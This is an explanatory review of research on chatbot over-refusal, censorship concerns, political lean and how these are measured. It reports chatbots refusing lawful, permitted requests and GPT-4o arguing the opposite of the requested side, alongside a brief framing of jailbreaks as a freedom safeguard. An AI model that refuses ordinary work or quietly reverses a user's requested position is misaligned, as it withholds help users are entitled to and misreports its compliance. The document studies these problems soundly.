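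Better safety research can also help censors because, as Ball and Hackemann note, a more accurate safety classifier is also a more accurate censorship classifier. This accuracy may matter a great deal to a censor. A crude keyword filter that blocks thousands of harmless requests ruins the product and makes the censorship obvious, whereas a precise one could hide a single subject and leave everything else working. Ball and Hackemann point mainly to Chinese rules for chatbots and Elon Musk's changes to Grok as evidence that misuse has already begun. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found substantially higher refusal rates in models from China than in models from elsewhere.

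### Two tests of misuse

If every form of alignment suppresses something, Ball and Hackemann must distinguish misuse from ordinary use. They concede that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that researchers' own backgrounds influence their judgments. They therefore limit themselves to two kinds of use that they think count as misuse even on the strictest view. The first violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression, thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The second serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can neither see nor challenge the decisions.

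Under the human-rights test, it is clearly censorship for a state to order models to refuse to criticize its ruling party, but a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb. ChatGPT's refusal in 2024 to answer general questions about how to vote is a less clear case. Access to information is one of the rights included in the test, but people could find the same information with a web search.

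The test about private interests can be read broadly or strictly. When a chatbot declines to quote Lenny Bruce, the company is presumably protecting its reputation, and the user can't read the rule or appeal against it. If that is enough to meet the test, much everyday over-caution counts as misuse. The strict reading would require someone to show that the company put its own interests ahead of its users', which outsiders can seldom find out.

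### Should alignment research stop?

Ball and Hackemann argue that not all alignment is censorship. They cite press reports of suicides that they blame on missing or faulty alignment, and they expect criminals and terrorists to get more help from models without safeguards. They also expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with more autonomy and less human oversight, since a mistake can then do harm before anybody reads the output.

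These are good reasons to keep working on alignment, but they don't justify everything that companies do with it. They concern people in crisis, dangerous capabilities and loss of control over autonomous systems, so they don't help decide, for example, whether a chatbot should write a rude poem about a president.

Ball and Hackemann propose public oversight, tests that can detect suppression without the developer's cooperation, competition between models, and user education. They also ask their colleagues to think harder about misuse. They observe that the guidelines of the conference that gave them the award offered authors a ready-made sentence to use when the social implications of their work are well established.

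Some people would go further and stop alignment research altogether. Ball and Hackemann make the best argument for that view, an objection to paternalism. If an adult explicitly asks for content, perhaps it is nobody else's business whether he gets it. People can write radical pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect each document. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) are a safeguard for freedom, like the private networks that people in repressive countries use to get round internet blocks.

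The comparison with Word is strongest for political writing. The Oversight Board recorded a refusal by Claude Opus 4 in which one of the reasons was that protest material could "be used in ways I cannot predict or control", which is also true of any printed pamphlet. The comparison is weaker for technical help, because Word adds nothing to a weapon design that the user couldn't have worked out alone, while a capable model might. It is weaker still for suicide, because the company often cannot tell whether the user is an adult or what state of mind they are in.

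Others think the whole warning is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in liberal democracies should protect citizens from the worst abuses. Ball and Hackemann answer that legal protection depends on the rule of law and on a state's ability to enforce its rules against foreign developers. They add that American free-speech law might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model. They don't directly answer the point about bans, but one reply is that a ban is obvious and deprives the country of a useful tool, whereas a government that controls a model's answers can keep using the model.

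### No neutral model to go back to

People who dislike alignment sometimes believe that a model is honest until developers train the honesty out of it. In the discussion under *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano described this as the belief that AI has a truth-seeking disposition "above human meddling". He thought the default disposition wasn't so good, and that developers had cruder ways to change a model's behaviour even without alignment.

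Fisher and colleagues make the fuller case that no neutral model exists. By political neutrality they mean impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that:

- Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so adopting it already means taking a position.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also political views.
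- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody could confirm that a model had achieved neutrality, since its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are partly hidden.

Neutrality also faces technical obstacles besides the biases of the training text and the annotators. A model picks its words partly by chance, so even one that was neutral on average could give a biased reply.

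They still think developers should try. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways of getting nearer to it:

| Technique | What it involves | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Giving no answer | The user gets no help, and refusing only one side is itself biased |
| Avoidance | Giving a related answer that sidesteps the question | Confusion, and sometimes an unintended endorsement |
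| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable viewpoint | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling the answer as biased | The biased answer can still influence the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and matching topics alike | Answers are less personal |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | Users may become more entrenched |
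| System transparency | Publishing the model's overall leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and possibly more unsafe models |

A developer cannot adopt all of these kinds of neutrality at once. Uniform neutrality requires a model to give nearly the same answer to a request regardless of what it knows about the user, while reflective neutrality requires different answers for users with different politics. Either could reasonably be called neutrality.

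Fisher and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They turned the articles of the Universal Declaration into 48 questions and decided beforehand that the right response was a straight answer, with no balancing of views. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies and sidestepped the question in another 16.7%. Was Claude too cautious about human rights, or more neutral than GPT-4o? The answer depends on whether human rights are a political opinion, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of desired responses was subjective. (GPT-4o also classified the replies, and human checks on a small sample showed 75% agreement.)

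This argument works against the claim that removing alignment would leave an unbiased model, but not against Wang and Göksel, who never asked for one. If even silence favours the stronger side, then deciding what a model should say about politics is political, which is their second premise. The impossibility of perfect neutrality also doesn't excuse a large, avoidable lean, just as the impossibility of perfect accuracy doesn't excuse a newspaper for making things up.

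### Declining to write and silencing someone else

An AI refusing to write a flyer is obviously different from a police officer tearing one down. The user who asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a flyer about Xi Jinping could still write it himself or try another model. Christiano took roughly this view of early complaints about ChatGPT. He thought people were overstating the "censorship", and that other existing limits on free speech deserved the word more.

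Ownership also matters, because a chatbot is a company's product and not a public square. Fisher and colleagues note that companies have free-speech rights too. When a commenter under Christiano's post complained that AI developers did not share his values, the reply was that people with different values can still build products he would like, and that he could choose among them.

Wang and Göksel say that AI companies describe a model's output as content they produce, because this helps them in copyright disputes, whereas social media platforms say they only host what users post. If the output is the company's own speech, declining to produce it looks like an editor's decision. But the company may then be liable for whatever the model does produce, which gives it a reason to refuse too much. In Wang and Göksel's example, Instagram users could share lock-picking diagrams, while ChatGPT refused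 requests for the same information.

The difference between declining and silencing is clearest when a person wants help expressing something he already thinks. It is less clear when he wants to find something out, because half an answer leaves him worse off even though nobody has stopped him from speaking. Ball and Hackemann cite a Reuters Institute survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% of respondents between 2024 and 2025, and looking for information was the main use.

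Alignment researchers also object that much of their work has nothing to do with policing content. Christiano wants to help people "get AI to do what they want" and is especially interested in making models honest. A model that ignores instructions and sticks to a lie is no freer than one that follows them. On this view, companies decide separately what their models should refuse, then use the same techniques to carry out that decision.

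Wang and Göksel describe most alignment work as, in substance, the kind of training that produces refusals. A reply under Christiano's post said that even for ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness were each "bigger deals than political correctness". Neither side gives figures for how much of alignment consists of refusals.

The distinction between helping users and policing them is real, but it gives users limited protection. By Christiano's definition, a well-aligned model does what its designer wants whenever the designer and the user disagree. He also doubs that anyone could build a technique that can serve humanity's overall values but not those of a smaller group. Ball and Hackemann start from much the same premise and conclude that researchers should guard against misuse of their methods, while Christiano concludes that people should fight the bad applications and leave the research alone.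 The two conclusions are compatible, although Christiano asks more of the public than of his colleagues.

Dangerous instructions are a special case because a company can withhold them without taking a view on any idea. The harm in a recipe for a pathogen comes from what readers can do with it, whether or not they agree with it. Wang and Göksel themselves ask where to draw the line for "responsible content moderation", which suggests they would accept some limits.

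The exception can grow, though. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government could use national security as a pretext to widen the legal meaning of "harmful content." Lock-picking is also a capability that a burglar can use, but diagrams are widely available. The case for refusing is strongest when the possible harm is very great and the model would give real help that the user couldn't easily find elsewhere. Most of the refusals that critics complain about are far from meeting those conditions.

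### Few developers and hidden rules

People can follow the advice to use another product only if a suitable one exists. Wang and Göksel think AI is even more concentrated than social media. In early 2025, the fully open models could not match the best closed ones. Ball and Hackemann add that making a separate version for each country is expensive, so a developer might apply the strictest government's rules to everyone.

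Christiano expected competition to keep developers' power in check, but he admitted that choice wouldn't remove the resentment. He compared the situation to having unusual taste in houses. A person may find a home he likes, but he has to search harder for it and still spends time in other people's ugly ones. People who dislike a developer's choices can also train their own model if they have the money and skill. Another commenter said that after the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion filtered sexual images out of its training data, at least one user bought a machine with four expensive AI chips to train his own version.

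Fisher and colleagues hoped that models with different leanings would let users compare answers, as newspaper readers can. They thought this variety had yet to emerge in 2025, since most models they knew of leaned the same way. Comparing models would also require companies to disclose how their models lean, which few did. Even disclosure might not be enough, because experiments they cited found that biased models could sway people who knew about the bias.

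A flat refusal is easy to notice. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told instead that schools serve children between 5 and 18. That user might suspect something, but a user who gets a fluent answer with one argument missing probably won't. For this reason, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* separates hard censorship, such as an error message, from soft censorship, such as evasive language. Counting only refusals misses soft censorship.

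Even when a model openly refuses a request, the user learns little about why. Wang and Göksel point out that outsiders can't easily check any explanation the company offers, because retraining a model to do so would cost far too much.

One commenter under Christiano's post suggested that OpenAI say prominently in ChatGPT that the model follows the preferences of raters the company selected. Users could then be angry with OpenAI instead of with the whole idea of steering a model. Wang and Göksel want standard transparency reports and a way to appeal. Facebook users can appeal when the company removes a post, and a few of those cases reach the Oversight Board, but the Australian user who wanted a flyer about Xi could only ask again.

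## Lawful speech that harm rules block

A programmer may ask a chatbot how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this request as an example of over-refusal, because a cautious model may decline when it sees "kill" next to the name of an animal. The model would then be applying a rule the company wrote for something else to a similar-looking request that the company has no objection to.

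Many complaints from civil libertarians are that rules against harm block lawful requests that few people would want to block.

### Why the rules catch too much

Models and classifiers learn to recognize harmful requests from examples, and they often judge a request by its wording. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who wanted help creating a website for debatable content, "with a focus on freedom of speech". Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, replied that it could not create a website featuring debatable content. Many of the mistaken refusals in the study concerned persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects.

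Vague rules make this worse. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024), written for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared the policies of six chatbots with international human rights law. That law does not bind private companies, but it requires limits on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. None of the six companies defined misinformation precisely or explained which harms justified banning it. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, banned "content that may spread misinformation". Cohere included "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures" in its definition but did not say who would decide what was false.

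The think tank's 2025 edition, *That Violates My Policies*, found only modest improvement at eight companies. xAI had no rules on hate speech or disinformation. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI listed exactly which groups its hate-speech rule protected. DeepSeek banned content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". No company clearly exempted journalists or researchers, although Google said it might make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

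An annotator enforcing a ban on "vulgar" content can't tell where the ban ends and will probably err on the side of caution. But a policy's wording only partly explains what a model refuses. In the 2025 edition, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI each scored 4 out of 16 for their policies, and their models accepted 91%, 95% and 80% of the controversial requests in the test. Anthropic scored higher for its policies, with 7, but its model accepted fewer of the requests, 73%.

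Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also think that chatbots need looser rules than social media, because a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who requested it, while a hateful post reaches people who never asked for it. They would therefore apply most limits on hateful material when someone publishes it. But they found that the chatbots' rules were broader than those of social media platforms. The platforms' rules had already expanded, from protecting fewer than five categories of people on average in 2011 to 12 in 2020. One objection is that a chatbot can write a thousand posts in the time a person takes to write one. The two accept that companies may have reasons to make contentious posts slightly harder to produce.

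### Blame and liability

A company usually has more to fear from a bad answer than from a refusal. If a chatbot tells a racist joke, the user can post a screenshot and reporters will ask the company to explain it, whereas a user who gets a refusal will usually give up or try another product. The Trump poem was an exception, because the refusal looked partisan. The essay in Time linked this caution to the backlash against social media companies after the 2016 election, the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, and conceded that it might be good business. When a user asked Gemini to quote Lenny Bruce, it declined and warned that his words "could be hurtful or even harmful to certain audiences", although the only audience was that user.

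Legal liability, which Wang and Göksel also mention, gives companies another reason to refuse. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose model writes the text. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite scholars who think it doesn't, except where the model reproduces material from its training data. If a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, the company may be liable for the statement as its own. In Europe, according to The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act encourage companies to restrict contentious but lawful content, because companies that fail to reduce "systemic risk" could face penalties.

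Legal uncertainty explains general caution better than it explains particular refusals. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama wrote test requests whose answers would be lawful and create no liability, and the chatbots still refused many of them. Training meant to prevent defamation may also have made the models wary of ordinary arguments about abortion, but nobody outside the companies can check.

### When harmful requests are rare

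Even with a clear rule and an excellent classifier, most of what a company blocks may be harmless. Suppose that a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

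About 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. The classifier makes few mistakes per request, but it has nearly 10,000 times as many harmless requests to make mistakes about. In general:

share of blocked requests that are harmful = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of all requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, catching more harmful requests barely changes the result. A classifier that caught all 100 would still block 9,999 harmless requests. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If f fell from 1% to 0.1%, about 9% of the blocked requests would be harmful, and at 0.01%, about half would be.

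The original classifier blocks 101 harmless requests for every harmful one, so it is worth using only if stopping one harmful request matters more than avoiding 101 needless refusals. It is clearly worth using against requests for help making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people, because an epidemic can't be undone. But 101 needless refusals are far too many to prevent one crude joke, which a company could apologise for.

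The calculation also assumes that each correct refusal prevents the harm. If nine out of ten people with harmful requests could get the same material from a search engine, there would be about 1,010 needless refusals for each harm prevented. This weakens the case for blocking Bruce's routines or lock-picking diagrams.

Election information is a harder case because a wrong answer can keep someone from voting, and the lost vote cannot be recovered. In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot and AI search would answer before the 2024 American presidential election. OpenAI's instruction to ChatGPT about voting was a similar restriction. But a company can reduce the risk of misleading voters by sending users to the official website while still discussing the rest of the subject.

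False alarms are also spread unevenly among users. Suppose all 9,999 wrongly blocked requests came from biologists who had sent 50,000 requests between them. The average error rate would still be 1%, but the chatbot would refuse one in five of the biologists' requests. This is an extreme case, but a virologist's questions resemble a bioterrorist's far more than a cook's do. Security researchers have the same problem, because testing an employer's network takes much of the same knowledge as breaking into one. These specialists get most of the wrongful refusals in the areas where the case for safeguards is strongest.

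### How often chatbots refuse

The Future of Free Speech tested chatbots as well as reading their policies. In January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama sent 28 requests to each chatbot, on subjects such as abortion, transgender athletes and whether the virus that causes Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. Ten of the requests asked for the arguments behind a position, and 18 asked for a Facebook post, usually in favour of one side. Five chatbots gave usable results, and on average they accepted 59% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote none of the Facebook posts.

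For *That Violates My Policies*, researchers expanded the test to 64 requests and ran it on eight models in August and September 2025:

| Model in 2025 | Accepted in 2024, earlier model | Accepted in 2025 | Arguments, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4 | not tested | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta Llama 4 | not tested | 95% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | not tested | 95% | 100% | 93% |
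| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 91% | 100% | 85% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | not tested | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 73% | 100% | 58% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | not tested | 53% | 75% | 40% |

All three companies that were in both tests improved, Google and Anthropic greatly. The requests differed between the tests, but Facebook posts made up a similar share of both (about 64% in the first and 63% in the second), so an easier mix of tasks doesn't explain the change. The samples were small, though, and the researchers chose the subjects themselves, asked each question once and used only English. These companies have released newer models since then.

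Most of the refused requests were for Facebook posts. A model that will list the arguments against transgender women competing in women's sport, but won't write a post making them, is withholding help with writing rather than information. Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, and only on subjects that are sensitive in China.

A high acceptance rate can also make a chatbot seem more open than it is. In 2024, the researchers asked Pi why some people oppose transgender women's participation in women's tournaments. Its answer had 55 words on the reasons and 92 on why they were wrong. The researchers counted this as acceptance because the answer included the requested information.

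In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) tried to avoid hand-picking subjects by sampling 50 headlines from 30 American news sites and using AI models to turn them into 264 questions. They then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 to answer each question both ways and to write a social media post for each side. No model refused any request. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time, compared with 6% for Grok and 3% for Gemini.

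GPT-4o was asked to argue that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, but it wrote that silencing educators "undermines the very essence of academic freedom". It reversed the requested position on four of the five questions about free speech, apparently to avoid arguing against free speech. Another model judged which side each post took and agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so some reversals may be scoring errors. Such errors can hardly explain the difference between GPT-4o's 22% and Gemini's 3%.

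The other researchers counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, while Greene and Shapiro counted it separately, so the finding that no model refused contradicts the other results less than it seems to. Contradicting the request is a kind of soft censorship, and arguably worse than refusing.

### Refusing more does not make a model safer

Computer scientists measure over-refusal with benchmarks, standard sets of requests that sound harmful but aren't. One called XSTest has 250 such requests, along with unsafe ones of similar form. Another, OR-Bench, consists of borderline requests that resemble unsafe instructions. Al Hasan and Biswas gave these two benchmarks and two others about demographic groups to 21 models that anyone can download, and had other AI models judge more than 7.1 million answers. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often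 it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, they report these results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata, a model from India, refused four in ten harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to more than one in ten toxic ones. Qwen did well on both measures. A company therefore can't defend a high refusal rate simply by saying safety requires it.

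*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how training a model to reject more toxic requests can also make it reject more requests that merely look toxic. Simply making the model more cautious trades one kind of error for the other, but teaching it to distinguish the two kinds of request can reduce both.

Most of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested are small or old, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026. Over-refusal persists in newer models, at least in those that take spoken requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Every model's average refusal rate fell when the researchers added a written description of the background. These benchmarks consist of difficult cases, so the scores don't mean that the models refuse half of ordinary questions.

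Refusals are also becoming harder to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, so searching for a stock phrase would find most of them. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons. Researchers increasingly use another model to judge the responses, but in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), the judge marked Anthropic's models as engaging with harmful requests when they had directed the user to support services. A judge that made the same error on a harmless request would miss an over-refusal.

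### Speech about minorities

Rules against hate speech can also block speech by the people they are meant to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas cite research from 2020 and 2021 finding that toxicity classifiers often treated words for identity groups as signs of harm because their training data was skewed. A word list that blocks "gay" and "lesbian" to remove pornography will also remove stories about coming out. A classifier trained mostly on standard English may mistake ordinary expressions in another dialect for abuse.

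Al Hasan and Biswas found that the problem persists in some later language models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 11.5% of those mentioning Latinos. In one example, a person called Judaism "my heritage and my identity" and expressed pride in being Jewish. Llama 3 8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory or offensive. The same model refused only 2.8% of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, so the highest refusal rates come from material closer to actual hate speech.

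These refusals did not protect everyone equally well. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of the toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study. When a user asked DeepSeek's model which three words best described the mentally ill and offered two lists of insults, the model picked one. A company that looks only at its overall refusal rate would miss both problems.

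### A partial answer instead of a refusal

OpenAI has tried to avoid some of this by no longer training its models to choose between full compliance and outright refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Its older model o3 had learned to decide based on what the user seemed to intend. It fully answered a technical question about wiring an igniter for a material common in fireworks, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

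The new training judges the answer instead. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy, and another measures how helpful it is. The model's reward is the two scores multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

For example, a complete answer to a dangerous question might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the general explanation.

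OpenAI also relaxed the rule itself. Its models had refused anything that too closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, they consider whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so they can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. They still refuse a user who says they plan to blow up a building, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and by 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so they also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the method, compared with 87% from the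 model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the first model more helpful 53% of the time and the second more helpful 30%.

A separate test used 620 requests related to biological risks, some of them harmless. In the comparison of the smaller models, the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale without reducing safety. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's, with 14.7% of its unsafe answers carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model trained this way is probably better for a biologist than one that refuses every question about viruses.

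All of this comes from OpenAI, which wrote the policy, trained the models and ran the tests. In the comparison of the smaller models, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious requests but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. A model could also gain a point on the helpfulness scale by replacing a bare refusal, which scored 1, with general safety advice, which scored 2.

The method also doesn't help when critics object to the rule itself. In the Future of Free Speech test, which began about two weeks after OpenAI published the paper, GPT-5 still refused 13 of the 40 Facebook posts. Partial answers may also make restrictions harder to notice, although OpenAI's scoring rewards a model for being open about what it won't do. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

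When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5 the fireworks question, it withheld the specifications and referred them to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed pyrotechnician. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit model without numbers. That might help a beginner, but a licensed pyrotechnician would still need the numbers.

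## Do models lean politically, and how is it measured?

Over-refusal becomes a political complaint when critics say a chatbot helps one side and refuses the other. On 12 September 2026, Erica Knight, a conservative publicist who advises the FBI's director, asked ChatGPT to improve a promotional post about Vice President JD Vance. It refused to "strengthen a political endorsement" but offered to write something neutral about his record. She then gave it a promotional post about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and it returned a version that called him "a formidable presidential candidate in 2028". *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, presented the two replies as evidence that ChatGPT is innately biased against Republicans.

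Most researchers who have tested the leading models find that they lean left by default, though the size of the lean depends heavily on the test. Knight's two requests add very little to that evidence.

### What one pair of requests can show

A chatbot picks its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request in one chat and accept it in the next. Suppose ChatGPT refused 30% of requests to polish an endorsement, whoever the politician was. If a user asked once for Vance and once for Newsom, it would refuse only the Vance request 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7) and only the Newsom request equally often. If 100 people tried this, about 21 would have a screenshot like Knight's, and they would be much more likely to post their results than the roughly 58 who saw no difference.

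In January 2026, a screenshot showed ChatGPT declining to persuade a user to vote for Donald Trump but making the case for Kamala Harris. Elon Musk replied "True". According to Livemint's *Did ChatGPT convince users to vote for Kamala Harris?*, another user then made a similar request and got an answer for Trump.

Knight's two posts may also have differed in more than the name. The article quotes ChatGPT's replies but neither post in full, so a reader can't tell whether one was a plainer endorsement. ChatGPT might treat a sitting vice president differently from a governor. Her account's history could also have affected the replies. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) describes work by Princeton researchers who found that ChatGPT's political answers change when it can draw on a user's past conversations.

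A sound test would give both parties exactly the same posts. A researcher could take 20 pairs of politicians in similar offices, one from each party, and write ten posts that would suit any of them. Putting each name into each post and sending every version five times, in new chats with memory off, makes 1,000 requests per party. Suppose the model refuses 30% of the Republican requests and 20% of the Democratic ones. How far the researcher can trust that ten-point gap depends on the number of requests:

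| Requests per party | Refused, Republican | Refused, Democratic | Measured gap | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 points | −28 to +48 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 points | −2 to +22 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 10 points | +6 to +14 |

The range comes from

gap ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

where p and q are the two refusal rates and n is the number of requests per party. Only the largest test rules out a gap of zero. Even that range is a little too narrow, because five runs of one post tell the researcher less than five different posts would.

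Researchers also need control pairs, such as two Republicans, to see how much answers differ when the party is the same. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models analyse legally equivalent conflicts between different countries, includes such pairs. It also shows why researchers should count refusals separately. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Much of the measured bias in the Qwen models disappeared when the researchers left out pairs with refusals or rejected premises.

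Graders shouldn't know which politician an answer is about or which model wrote it. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three AI judges scored each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers used the median score and had people check a sample. They also resubmitted some refused prompts up to five times. This is reasonable when measuring opinions but would hide the refusals Knight complained about, so they reported first-attempt refusals separately.

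### Political quizzes

Much of the early research gave models the quizzes that people take to find out their own politics, rather than testing how models help with writing. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, with no neutral option. The test then places them on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian.

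The researcher David Rozado has tested models this way since the first weeks of ChatGPT and has repeatedly found them left of centre. In *New results of state of the art LLMs*, he gave a later generation of models four different tests and got the same result, although Grok-3 was closer to the middle on average.

The main objection is that a quiz may create the opinion it is meant to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of the 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass had pressed models to choose one of the test's four options. They gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Five chose a valid option at most once, and even the model that chose most often failed to do so on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63% argued both sides. The researchers then increased the pressure,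 eventually telling the models that unless they chose an option, the user would lose their job and the user's grandmother would die. Some models then chose, but GPT-4 hardly ever did.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its position on the chart shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. They also asked two models to give their views in free text, such as a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly disagreed with something they had mostly agreed with in the quiz. Most of the changes on economic questions were towards the right.

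These results cast more doubt on estimates of how far left a model is than on the claim that it leans left. Both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings of the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass partly because Rozado found the same direction across many questionnaires. That agreement offers some support, but questionnaires that all force a choice may share the same fault.

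Researchers can deal with the wording problem by putting each question to a model in many different ways. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, put each to the models in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each version. A model that merely followed the wording would show a lean near zero. The open models tested mostly favoured more social welfare and environmental protection and opposed tighter limits on migration, but most showed hardly any lean on law and order.

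Quizzes are still in use. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers gave several leading models statements from Denmark's candidate tests. They advise against using chatbots for political guidance, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given quizzes, only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

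### Comparing models with people

A quiz's designer decides where the centre is. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues instead used opinion polls as the standard, because polls record what real groups of people think. Their tool, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers with American polling, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* explains. Santurkar said that certain models often express only the dominant view within a group, much as the preference formula would predict.

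This method still depends on survey questions, and matching the public isn't the same as being neutral. A model that perfectly reflected American opinion would still take the majority's side on most questions.

Rozado also compared the wording of models' policy recommendations with the language of members of Congress and found that models use more terms typical of Democrats. Rozado cautions that it is hard to establish what ordinary language looks like, so the comparison has no neutral baseline. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combined this method with three others: the political lean of the recommendations, the sentiment of what models wrote about politicians, and political tests. By all four measures, most chatbots of the time leaned left.

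In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest study of how readers perceive political slant in models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, making 180,126 assessments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people thought nearly every model leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions.

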